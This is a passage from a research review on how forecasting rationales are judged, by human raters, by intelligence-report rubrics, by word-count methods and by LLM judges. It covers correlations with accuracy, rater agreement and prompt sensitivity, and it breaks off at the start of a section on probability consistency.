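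The research organisation RAND ran a student competition with Metaculus on 21 policy questions, including North Korean nuclear testing and the risk of coups in Africa. Besides the accuracy prizes, it paid for comments that identified an important driver of the outcome and explained how it should affect the forecast. Six students shared $3,800 for 24 winning comments, with a cap of $1,600 per person. One student wrote 13 of the winning comments but was not among the five most accurate forecasters whom RAND listed. Two of those five each won a commentary prize for a single comment. This is far too few people to show whether good commenters forecast well, but it shows that separate prizes can reward different people.

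Metaculus also ran commenting prizes with GiveWell, which evaluates charities. GiveWell wanted the comments as outside feedback on its work, so a good comment could be worth paying for even if the commenter's forecasts were inaccurate. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* explains that one commenter reached the $1,500 cap partway through a ninth-place prize. The organisers found their rules ambiguous on this point and added a "10.5th place".

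### Ratings and accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues compared ratings with accuracy in two datasets. For the one from the last season of ACE, they kept only yes/no questions and rationales with at least ten words and at least three ratings. This left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, or about eleven each. They measured each forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of up to eleven preceding forecasts by other people, which roughly adjusts for the question's difficulty. They measured each forecaster's accuracy by comparing that person's scores over the season with other people's scores on the same questions.

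The other set comes from Team Dynamics, a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on how team discussion affects accuracy. Forecasters estimated a quantity for each question by giving three numbers, which they thought the answer had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They first wrote rationales alone, and participants later rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for how much it helped them update their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues ranked the forecasts on each question by accuracy.

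| | ACE | Team Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales | 5,190 | 42,809 |
| What the raters judged | Usefulness and use of the checklist | Helpfulness for updating |
| Correlation with forecast-level accuracy | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Correlation with forecaster-level accuracy | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Forecasters in that comparison | 141 | 2,221 |

A correlation of 0.07 is close to useless for choosing between two forecasts. If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, the forecast with the better-rated rationale in a random pair would be the more accurate one about 52% of the time. A correlation of 0.19 would raise that to 56%. If forecasters' average ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with their accuracy, the better-rated of two forecasters would be the more accurate one about 63% of the time.

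The forecaster-level figures are higher partly because luck averages out over many questions. The ACE figure of 0.40 is for people with at least ten rated rationales, and it fell to 0.26 when Karvetski and colleagues included everyone with at least one. Diligence may also raise the forecaster-level figures. People who keep updating do better on the forecaster-level measure because it covers each question's whole life, while the forecast-level measure uses only a person's first forecast with a rationale. In the full ACE data, people who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24), although a rationale's length was unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast it came with. Raters may therefore be recognising hard-working forecasters more than well-reasoned forecasts. Comparing rationales by the same person would help to separate the two.

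The forecaster-level difference between the studies, 0.40 in ACE and 0.33 in Team Dynamics, could easily be chance. ACE had only 141 forecasters, so the 95% interval around its figure runs from about 0.25 to 0.53. The forecast-level difference is harder to attribute to chance because both samples contain thousands of rationales, though they cover only 87 questions in ACE and 24 in Team Dynamics.

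One possible explanation is the rubric, since a rater asked only whether a rationale helped can ignore the checklist and reward whatever changed their estimate. Selection may matter too, because ACE raters saw only rationales that the writers had marked as useful. These averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the full ACE sample. If this selection removed many of the worst rationales, it would weaken the correlation, because raters are best at spotting the worst ones.

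The studies also differ in what people forecast. A sensible 10% forecast scores badly whenever the event happens, while a sensible forecast of a quantity usually lands near the answer, so Team Dynamics may have measured accuracy with less noise than ACE. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because an automated text score did slightly worse in Team Dynamics than in ACE, although Karvetski and colleagues built the score on ACE data, which may have favored ACE. Having the same raters apply both rubrics to the same rationales would show how much the rubrics' wording matters.

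In ACE, ratings tracked the accuracy of individual forecasts only among the worst-rated rationales. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by rating. The worst-rated group had Brier scores 0.10 worse than the crowd median, and the third-worst group was only 0.05 worse. Within the middle and top thirds, better ratings were not associated with significantly better forecasts. Someone using these ratings could reasonably discard the worst rationales but would learn almost nothing by ranking the rest. Comment prizes, however, require judges to rank the best rationales. In Team Dynamics, better ratings were associated with better forecasts within all three thirds, though most strongly in the bottom third.

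### Length, facts and confidence

ACE raters liked long rationales. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which allows for diminishing returns, so going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225. Length accounts for about 38% of the variation in ratings, but its correlation with forecast-level accuracy in the same sample was −0.03. Team Dynamics used a different rubric, and the correlation between length and helpfulness was still 0.53, higher than for any of the reasoning patterns that Karvetski and colleagues measured.

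Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, had found nearly the same thing in 8,498 comments from the same ACE platform, where length alone predicted ratings with a correlation of 0.59. They partly defend the raters, arguing that length was probably a sign of thoroughness because the writers had no strong incentive to write long comments. That defence depends on the incentive staying weak. Once ratings carry a prize, writers who notice the preference can write longer comments without being more thorough.

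Karvetski and colleagues had a language model label each rationale for dozens of reasoning patterns to see what else raters responded to. Raters mostly rewarded and penalized the right patterns, but gave them the wrong weights. They gave higher ratings to rationales that used facts, reasoned concretely or paid attention to timing, all of which were associated with better forecasts. They gave lower ratings to gut feeling, oversimplification and one-sided evidence, which were associated with worse forecasts.

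Karvetski and colleagues ran two regressions on the same features of rationales, one predicting ratings and the other predicting forecast-level accuracy. Length had the largest weight in predicting ratings and a small negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence, such as writing that something will certainly happen, was the strongest predictor of an inaccurate forecast but had almost no effect on ratings. Across all the features, the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.06.

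The raters can be partly excused for missing the overconfidence, because they saw only the text, while the language model also saw the probability. A rationale that reads like a moderate case for No may come with a forecast of 1%, and only a reader who sees the 1% can object to it. Raters could give an initial mark, then see the probability and judge whether the reasons justify it. This might fix the problem without letting their agreement with the forecast influence the first mark.

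### How far raters agree

Two people who mark rationales at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this. If the raters agree on a share *a* of the rationales and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Karvetski and colleagues calculated it for 850 pairs of ACE raters who had at least 100 rationales in common. The average was 0.24 on the five-point scale, which is low. When they reduced the scale to two categories, marks above 3 and all the others, raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Those figures imply that raters would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, because most marks fell in the same category.

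Kappa falls when one rater is harsher than another, even if both rank the rationales in the same order. Harshness doesn't affect the correlation between two raters' marks, but the average correlation was still only 0.33.

Averaging helps a great deal. Under a standard formula, if the marks of any two raters have a correlation r, the averages of two separate panels of k raters should have a correlation of about

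kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.33, the average ratings from two panels of three would correlate at 0.60, and those from two panels of eleven at 0.84. ACE rationales had about eleven ratings each, so a fresh panel would have given them similar average marks. Disagreement between raters can't explain why the averages predicted forecast-level accuracy so poorly, because perfectly reliable averages would have raised the correlation only from 0.07 to about 0.08. The raters as a group had fairly stable preferences that had little to do with whether a particular forecast was accurate, so adding raters would mostly measure the same preferences more precisely.

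### Grading intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have graded written reasoning on a larger scale, and with less opportunity to check the grades. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a reform act in 2004 that required standards for analysis. The Director of National Intelligence set out these tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts should describe how credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, make their work relevant to the customer, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, judge accurately and use visuals where appropriate. The director's office turned the standards into a rubric, with a scale of poor, fair, good or excellent for most of them.

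Under the rubric's standard for accurate judgment, raters classify the judgment as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned instead of checking it against events. This shows how difficult it is to grade a report before anyone knows what happened.

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested whether different people would give a report the same grade. Their 15 raters had or were working towards research degrees in the humanities, and all had marked essays before. The raters practised on sample reports for two hours, until they seemed to share an understanding of the rubric. Then, over four working days, each graded the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. Marcoci and colleagues left out the standard about changes from earlier judgments because the reports had no predecessors.

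They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between reports rather than differences between raters. By the convention they used, values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.60 to 0.74 are good.

| Raters averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

Marcoci and colleagues conclude that a report needs at least three raters. Three is barely enough, and the 95% interval for three raters ran from 0.42 to 0.80, so the result depends a lot on which three an organisation picks. The single-rater figure is close to the correlation of 0.33 between ACE raters, even though the Directive 203 rubric is much more detailed and its raters had practised together. A more detailed rubric may not improve agreement much.

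Removing a bad criterion can improve reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Raters disagreed most about the visuals criterion, which hardly mattered for these problems. Without it, three raters reached a reliability of 0.759, almost as high as six raters using the full rubric.

The raters also complained that the rubric encouraged "box-ticking". One felt that it rewarded reports for adding headings and separating information, even when they did it badly. Another pointed out that a report could lose marks for explaining a probability wrongly but still get "fair" for not explaining it at all. An analyst who knows this has a reason to leave the explanation out.

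These were simple, self-contained problems, and the raters were not intelligence professionals. Experienced assessors might be more consistent, but real reports are harder to judge. Marcoci and colleagues could not say which effect would be larger.

Even reliable grades would not show that the standards identify good analysis. Van Gelder (2019) explains in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that testing this would require an independent measure of a report's quality, which does not exist. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the tradecraft norms came mostly from the common sense of prominent insiders rather than systematic testing, and that some current practices could be making analysis worse.

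According to National Intelligence University (2024), the directive's champions and many of its critics agree that its standards improve on what came before and raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". That would fit the ACE ratings, which identified weak forecasts but could not rank good ones. But this is an opinion, and nobody has tested it the way researchers used the ACE data to test the forecasters' ratings. Agencies could test it by having analysts attach probabilities to questions that will resolve.

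### Rating for usefulness

All of this counts against human ratings only if they are meant to predict accuracy. If they are meant to help readers, a longer rationale with more facts may well be more useful, even if the probability is no more accurate, and readers are the obvious people to judge that. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* notes that forecasting groups such as Good Judgment, the Swift Centre and Samotsvety give their clients private justifications for their forecasts. It also warns that insights get lost when a crowd writes its rationales as prose. Ratings can help by showing readers which few of several hundred comments to open.

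Schwartz and colleagues tested whether highly rated comments helped their readers. Ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with how often readers changed their forecasts after reading a comment, but only 0.01 with how often those changes improved accuracy. The second correlation is weak evidence against the ratings, because many comments had prompted only one change and the measure was therefore very noisy. Most changes in the accountability experiment were improvements, so highly rated comments may still help more readers by persuading more of them to change their forecasts.

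Readers may think a rationale is useful because it makes them feel informed. Schwartz and colleagues found that raters favoured comments about business deals and material things, though these were no more useful in practice. Chang and colleagues warn that people may overestimate how much they learn from each other's explanations. An organisation that cares about usefulness should test it directly by giving some readers the rationale and others only the probability, then comparing their decisions or their answers about what would change the forecast.

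A more specific rubric might also help. RAND's judges looked for an important driver and an explanation of how it should affect the forecast. Readers can check whether a comment contains both, which they can't do with a criterion like "helpful", and a short comment can pass as easily as a long one.

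## Scoring rationales automatically

Few organisers can find eleven readers for every rationale, but software can read everything that forecasters write and apply the same criteria each time. The first programs counted words. Newer ones use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade a text against written criteria.

### Counting words

Psychologists often analyse text with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into categories and reports how much of a text falls into each. It counts "maybe" as tentative, "ago" as focused on the past and "soon" as focused on the future.

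In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) applied LIWC and other language measures to forecasts from Good Judgment Open. They kept 55,099 forecasts with written justifications, from 2,284 people, and compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The most accurate group wrote longer justifications, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47. They also used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, expressed uncertainty more often and referred more to the past. The least accurate group used more emotional language and wrote more about the present and future.

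Zong and colleagues then trained programs to tell the two groups apart from the text alone. The best programs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the task covered nearly everyone instead of only the extremes. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" counted in a forecaster's favour, while "it will be" and "will continue to" counted against.

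A harder test used only each person's first justification, from people whose writing was new to the programs. Of the 100 people one program ranked highest, 67 were in the better half of forecasters. Of the top 100 ranked by the Brier score of that same first forecast, 62 were. The difference of five could easily be chance, but the program's ranking does not require waiting for the question to resolve.

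These tests identify good forecasters, who may simply write in a certain way. Zong and colleagues tested whether text also identifies a person's better forecasts. They studied 19 financial analysts who had each made at least 100 forecasts of company earnings, and compared each forecast's error with the same analyst's usual error. A program based on BERT, an early language model, distinguished the most accurate forecasts from the least accurate 64% to 71% of the time.

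Good forecasters on Good Judgment Open expressed more uncertainty than bad ones, but individual analysts expressed less uncertainty in their accurate forecasts than in their inaccurate ones. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, while anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. A program that rewards hedging could therefore give higher scores to better forecasters, but also to each forecaster's less accurate forecasts.

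The analysts' results may partly reflect the program learning to recognise companies in trouble, whose earnings are hard for anyone to predict. The error measure divides by actual earnings, so it becomes very large when earnings are close to zero. One analyst predicted that the chemical company Olin would earn $1.63 a share, and it lost one cent, an error of 164 times the actual figure. Inaccurate forecasts also contained more negative words.

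### Looking for habits of reasoning

A word list can't be used to distinguish a forecaster who writes "last year" while working out a base rate from one who writes it while telling a story. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) tried to detect particular habits of reasoning instead. The main one was the use of comparison classes, the first item on the CHAMPS KNOW checklist. In one of their examples, the question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch was in 2017, which is at least the start of a base rate.

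Karvetski and colleagues built a detector for comparison classes using two rationales from each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, to tell the two kinds apart by their wording. Words such as "year", "average" and "below" mattered most. The detector's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human judgments of comparison class use, so it was useful but made plenty of mistakes.

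They also used an existing program that scores the complexity of a text from 1 to 7. It distinguishes dialectical complexity, which means weighing conflicting points (often with "however"), from elaborative complexity, which means adding reasons for the same conclusion (often with "moreover").

In ACE, the use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.32 with a person's accuracy over a season, the highest of any measure tested. Dialectical complexity had a correlation of 0.28. In a separate 2019 tournament with paid online workers, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20, respectively. The use of tentative words had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy in the 2019 tournament but only 0.03 in ACE, so a word list that works on one platform may not work on another.

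The detector also predicted accuracy better than the forecasters' own reports did. In ACE's last year, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Their ticks had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the detector, and agreed poorly with the detector's results.

But forecasters can use comparison classes more often without becoming much more accurate. After allowing for rationale length, Karvetski and colleagues found that process accountability raised the comparison-class score about as much as being a superforecaster did. The superforecasters' advantage in accuracy was nearly six times as large as the one associated with process accountability.

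### Sixty patterns and one prompt

Karvetski and colleagues, a mostly new team, replaced these detectors with an LLM judge in the 2026 paper that supplied the evidence on human ratings. Their method is called Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs). They wrote short descriptions of sixty reasoning patterns, drawing on forecasting practice and psychology, and predicted whether each would accompany better forecasts, worse ones or neither. Some patterns are familiar advice, such as using past data, while others are well-known mistakes, such as oversimplifying, and a few concern style, such as writing in the first person.

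The team then sent one prompt per forecast to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The prompt contained the question, the possible answers, the detailed rules for resolving the question, the date, the probability, the rationale and all sixty pattern descriptions. GPT-4o scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. Scoring every rationale in the main study cost about $400, less than a cent per rationale.

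The paper's example is a question about whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before January 1, 2014. On December 20, 2013, a forecaster gave this a 2% chance, explaining in two sentences that time was running out, that the United States kept making nuclear weapons part of the discussion, and that Kim had not yet signalled he was willing to do the same.

The paper doesn't give GPT-4o's scores for this rationale, but its descriptions of the patterns suggest what they should be. Timing should score 2, because the forecaster relies on the short time left. Statistical Reasoning should score 0, because the forecaster doesn't mention how often stalled talks restart. For the same reason, the rationale should score highly on Inside View, the pattern for considering only the current situation. The question also included a condition about the transfer of wartime command of South Korean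 forces. The forecaster never mentions it, so the rationale should earn no points for a close reading of the rules.

The judge must also compare the rationale with the probability. The pattern Forecast and Rationale Align applies when the reasons support the answer the forecaster thinks more likely, with a certainty that matches the probability. Here the reasons clearly support No. It is harder to say whether they justify 2% rather than 10%, though less than two weeks remained.

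### From sixty scores to one

Sixty scores are too many to compare with accuracy directly, so the last step combines them. An ordinary regression would give each pattern a weight, choosing the weights that best predict accuracy. But many of the patterns overlap, and some of the weights would only reflect chance. Karvetski and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights. It chooses the weights b that minimise

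average of (y − b₀ − b₁x₁ − … − b₅₀x₅₀)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |b₅₀|),

where y is accuracy, each x is a pattern's score on a standardised scale, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A pattern that improves the prediction by too little to cover its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. The formula has fifty patterns because the team first removed ten that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. It leaves out one further predictor, the rationale's length.

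The weighted sum is the EQM score. To avoid testing the weights on the questions used to choose them, the team divided the questions into five groups. They chose the weights using four groups, scored the rationales in the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored all five. They did the same with groups of forecasters to predict each forecaster's accuracy.

Nineteen patterns kept a nonzero weight at the forecast level and twenty at the forecaster level. The table shows the largest weights. Its two columns use different measures of accuracy, so the sizes of the weights can't be compared across columns.

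| Pattern | What it describes | Weight, forecast level | Weight, forecaster level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | Reasons match the probability | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Timing | Uses the time left | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Teaming Agree | Agrees with a teammate's point | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Calls an outcome inevitable or impossible | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Extreme Confidence | Says the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | 0 |
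| Confirmation Bias | Gives evidence only for the favoured outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | Reduces a complex situation to a simple view | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | Reasons don't match the probability | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Inside View | Ignores past events | 0 | −0.027 |

These weights are a poor guide to which habits are good. Each one measures what a pattern adds after the regression accounts for all the others, so credit is split unpredictably among similar patterns. Statistical Reasoning has a weight of only 0.001 at both levels, although the use of comparison classes was the best predictor in the 2022 study. At the forecaster level, most of the credit goes to Inside View, which is nearly the opposite of Statistical Reasoning. Two kinds of certainty have weights with opposite signs, perhaps because people tend to write "impossible" when the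 answer is obvious, though the regression can't confirm that.

### How much the score predicts

The main study covers 55,463 rationales on 368 yes/no questions from ACE. For comparison, Karvetski and colleagues built a second score in the same way from 122 older text measures, including LIWC, the complexity program and the comparison-class detector.

| | EQM score | Older text methods |
|---|---|---|
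| Correlation with forecast-level accuracy | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Share of variance | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Correlation with forecaster-level accuracy | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Share of variance | 26% | 15% |

The correlation squared is the share of variance in accuracy that a straight-line prediction from the score would explain. At the forecast level, the EQM score explains less than 4%.

Much of the accuracy of a single forecast is luck, which can't be predicted from the rationale, so even a perfect judge's scores for reasoning would correlate only modestly with accuracy. Still, a correlation of 0.19 is no higher than that of the helpfulness ratings in Team Dynamics, and a judge with that correlation would be only slightly better than chance at picking the more accurate of two forecasts.

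The improvement on older methods is clearest for individual forecasts, where the best single older measure had a correlation of 0.03 with accuracy and 13 of the patterns did better. At this level, 23 patterns had a clearly significant correlation with accuracy, and 21 of those correlations had the expected sign.

Like human ratings, the EQM score is best at finding weak forecasts, so it is better suited to flagging weak rationales than to awarding prizes. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by EQM score. Forecasts in the lowest group had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the crowd median, while those in the third-lowest were only 0.04 worse. Brier scores improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. For forecasters, the score remained somewhat informative in the higher groups, but at least half of the improvement within the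 bottom, middle and top thirds still came from the bottom third.

### Comparison with a track record

An organiser who already knows how forecasters performed last year may have little use for a text score. Karvetski and colleagues tested this by predicting forecasters' accuracy in one ACE season from information about the previous season and from what they did and wrote in the current one. The table gives the average correlations across three pairs of seasons.

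| Predictor | Accuracy of a forecast | Accuracy of a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| EQM score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of rationale | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy accounts for 49% of the variance between forecasters, and the EQM score accounts for 30%. A track record is clearly better for choosing people, but the EQM score is slightly better for choosing between forecasts, probably because it can change from one question to the next while a person's past accuracy stays the same.

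The 0.55 correlation may overstate how well the text of the rationales predicts accuracy, because some of it may reflect how many questions people answered. This part of the study multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, so that people who answered few questions moved towards the average. The regression behind the forecaster-level EQM score could also use the number of questions answered as a predictor. The 0.51 correlation in the main study doesn't have this problem.

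The EQM score is most useful for forecasters with no track record, because a newcomer's first rationale is available months before their average Brier score means much. The study does not show how much the EQM score adds once past accuracy is known, which would matter to an organiser with several seasons of data.

Karvetski and colleagues also tried using the score to improve a crowd's forecast. They ranked the first thirty forecasts on each question in different ways and combined only the top ten or twenty. Ranking people by past accuracy or by their forecaster-level EQM score gave the clearest gains. Ranking individual forecasts by their own EQM scores did little, especially when the crowd's forecast was the median. The score works well for removing bad forecasts, but a median already gives outliers little influence.

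The gain from the forecaster-level score would be harder to get in a live tournament, which would have to rank people on what they had written so far. The score averaged a person's rationales over the whole season, including ones written after the question had opened.

### Old questions and new ones

ACE ended in 2015, and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so the data may include the outcomes of many of the questions. If it shows that no talks took place, GPT-4o could rate a 2% forecast as more reasonable and a 60% forecast as more confused, even without being told to consider the outcome. This outcome bias would inflate the correlation.

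The best evidence against a large effect of outcome knowledge comes from Team Dynamics, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Karvetski and colleagues reworded five patterns to suit quantities and applied the weights from ACE without refitting them. The EQM score had a correlation of 0.16 with forecast-level accuracy and 0.46 with forecaster-level accuracy, explaining 2.6% and 21% of the variance. These correlations are only a little lower than in ACE, even though the questions, people and type of forecast were different. Knowledge of outcomes may explain part of the drop, but can't explain most of the original result.

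### Comparison with human raters

On the 5,190 ACE rationales that people had rated, the EQM score correlated with forecast-level accuracy at 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. GPT-4o's prompt included the probability, while the ACE raters saw only the text, so this comparison can't show that an LLM judges rationales better than trained forecasters do.

The scoring model saw each forecast's probability along with its rationale, and the pattern with the largest forecast-level weight compares the two. Some of the score's predictive power might therefore come from the number alone. A forecast of 95% on an event that the crowd considers unlikely will usually score badly, whatever the rationale says. The team tested six variations of the prompt, but none of them hid the probability. Rescoring the ACE rationales without it would show how much the text contributes.

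The EQM score also drew on past outcomes, because its weights came from a regression on accuracy in ACE's first three seasons. The human raters had to decide for themselves what mattered. They noticed many of the right patterns but weighted them badly, so a regression on human scores for the same sixty patterns might have done much better than their overall ratings. The LLM's advantage may therefore come partly from the regression weights rather than from how it read the rationales.

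In Team Dynamics, where raters judged only helpfulness, their ratings did slightly better than the EQM score on individual forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), but the EQM score was better at identifying good forecasters (0.46 against 0.33). It was also better at identifying good forecasters in ACE, although with only 141 people the difference was not significant. The evidence that automated scoring is better at finding good forecasters is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence on individual forecasts is mixed.

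### Whether the judge gives stable answers

Karvetski and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score all the ACE rationales. Very different scores would have left little reason to trust the first model's. Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.59, compared with 0.24 between pairs of human raters. Part of this gap comes from the difference in tasks, because it is easier to agree on whether someone mentions a deadline than on whether a rationale is useful. Agreement between the models also varied a lot by pattern, and on some patterns it was barely better than chance. The final results were similar. Gemini's scores gave correlations of 0.15 and 0.54, and averaging the two models' scores gave 0.19 and 0.55.

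Small changes to the prompt mostly had small effects. When the team shuffled the order of the patterns, GPT-4o gave the same score 89.5% of the time. When they no longer asked it to repeat each pattern's name beside the score, the rate fell to 82%.

Splitting up the prompt had a much larger effect, though it seems just as harmless. When the team took 500 rationales and asked about each pattern in a separate prompt, instead of all sixty together, only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, 75% stayed the same.

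Some of GPT-4o's new answers were absurd. It marked 497 of the 500 rationales as clearly misaligned with their probabilities, although with the full prompt it had found nearly every rationale aligned. It also marked 473 as clearly making an error in translating reasons into a number, a pattern so rare in the main study that the team dropped it.

GPT-4o probably interprets each pattern in light of the others on the list. When the prompt covers both alignment and misalignment, the model has to choose between them, but covering only misalignment seems to make a yes more likely. A score of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning outside the full list. This doesn't undermine the published correlations, which all come from the full list, but an organisation that shortens the list or adds patterns for its own field should check the scores against outcomes again instead of relying on those results.

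### Whether the patterns cause accuracy

A high score may show that someone is diligent or well informed without showing that the patterns improved the forecast. The forecaster may also have made up the written reasons afterwards to justify the forecast. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledged both problems and looked for a partial answer in ACE's training experiment, which had assigned people at random.

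One study compared 214 new forecasters who received training in probability with 199 who did not. Trained forecasters wrote longer rationales. Even after allowing for length, they scored higher on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and the use of facts. The course had taught these, so the scores respond to real changes in how people explain their forecasts.

Accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 standard deviations worse to 0.2 better, so the result doesn't rule out a useful gain. Analyses of larger ACE samples found that training helped. But this experiment gives no evidence that teaching people to show these patterns makes them more accurate, which it would need to do for the score to work as a training target.

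### Judging AI forecasters

All the evidence so far comes from human writers, who were often in a hurry. Half the rationales in the main ACE sample had 35 words or fewer. The EQM score is most useful for catching gut feelings, vague claims and reasons that don't fit the number, and AI systems probably produce fewer of these or hide them better. Metaculus tells its bots to state how much time is left before they give a probability, so almost all of them should score 2 for Timing, and that score would do little to separate good bots from bad ones. The ACE weights may therefore be of little use for judging AI rationales until someone tests them on a large set.

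Researchers have begun to apply other LLM judges to AI forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark well suited to this. It gives every model the same news sources and market prices, so differences between forecasts can't come from better searching. The models return a short rationale with each probability. An LLM judge has graded their reasoning on five criteria, but the benchmark's own scores use only the probabilities.

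In a small study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to predict the results of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, with prompts that described good legal reasoning in varying detail. Trained people and LLM judges both graded the answers. The LLM judges were consistent with one another but agreed only weakly with the trained people. High agreement between two models, like that between GPT-4o and Gemini, may therefore mean only that they share preferences.

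In the same study, a prompt written with expert help led GPT 5.4 to reason more comprehensively, but its predictions were no more accurate. Raina and colleagues describe the analyses as structurally complete but shallow. A judge that checks whether each expected element is present would reward such analyses.

Tests with known answers provide more evidence that accuracy and graded reasoning can diverge. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, studied nine fairly small open models on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model produced 16 reasoning traces per problem. The team estimated how confident a model was in each trace from the probabilities it had assigned to its least likely words, and kept the most confident 10%. GPT-4o-mini then graded a sample of these from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

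- internal consistency
- logical flow
- whether each step helps to solve the problem
- whether the trace sticks to the facts given

The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

The rankings changed a lot. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell to seventh, while a small DeepSeek model rose from eighth to second although it answered only 43% of problems correctly. On one set of mathematics problems, two models with the same 63.6% accuracy had reasoning scores 16.5 points apart. Phi-4-Reasoning often reached the right answer in traces that also contained badly degraded reasoning.

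The reversals come partly from a difference in what the two scores cover. Accuracy covers a single answer to every problem, while the reasoning score covers only the traces in which a model was most confident. A weak model can therefore get a high reasoning score if it is confident mainly when it reasons well. That skill is also worth knowing about in a forecaster, but it is different from reasoning well on every question.

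The judge also had the correct answer in its prompt. An unresolved forecast has no correct answer yet, and after resolution the outcome could bias the grade. Even with the answer, GPT-4o-mini's grades correlated at 0.73 with those of human annotators, and 78% were within one point of theirs. Being within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since a judge that always answered 4 would meet it for every 3, 4 and 5.

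Reasoning grades stabilized with fewer problems than accuracy did. With 25 problems, a model's measured accuracy typically varied by about 9 percentage points from sample to sample, while its reasoning grade, before any filtering by confidence, varied by less than 4. That stability would be useful in forecasting, where outcome scores need hundreds of questions. But a judge that simply rewarded length could produce equally stable grades. Stronger support comes from Pathak and colleagues' finding that models with higher filtered grades on one set of problems also tended to be more accurate on the others.

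## Checking the logic, the facts and the intermediate predictions

An LLM judge that reads a rationale as a whole may reward it for looking thorough. A grader can also check whether the rationale's probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic and whether the articles it cites support its claims. Many of the smaller predictions in it can eventually be checked against what happened. Each of these checks covers only part of the reasoning, but two people who apply the same one carefully should usually get the same result.

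### Why 60% and 50% lose money

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 60% chance of a ceasefire by June. A week later, with no new information, someone asks how likely it is that there will be no ceasefire by then, and the forecaster says 50%. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%.

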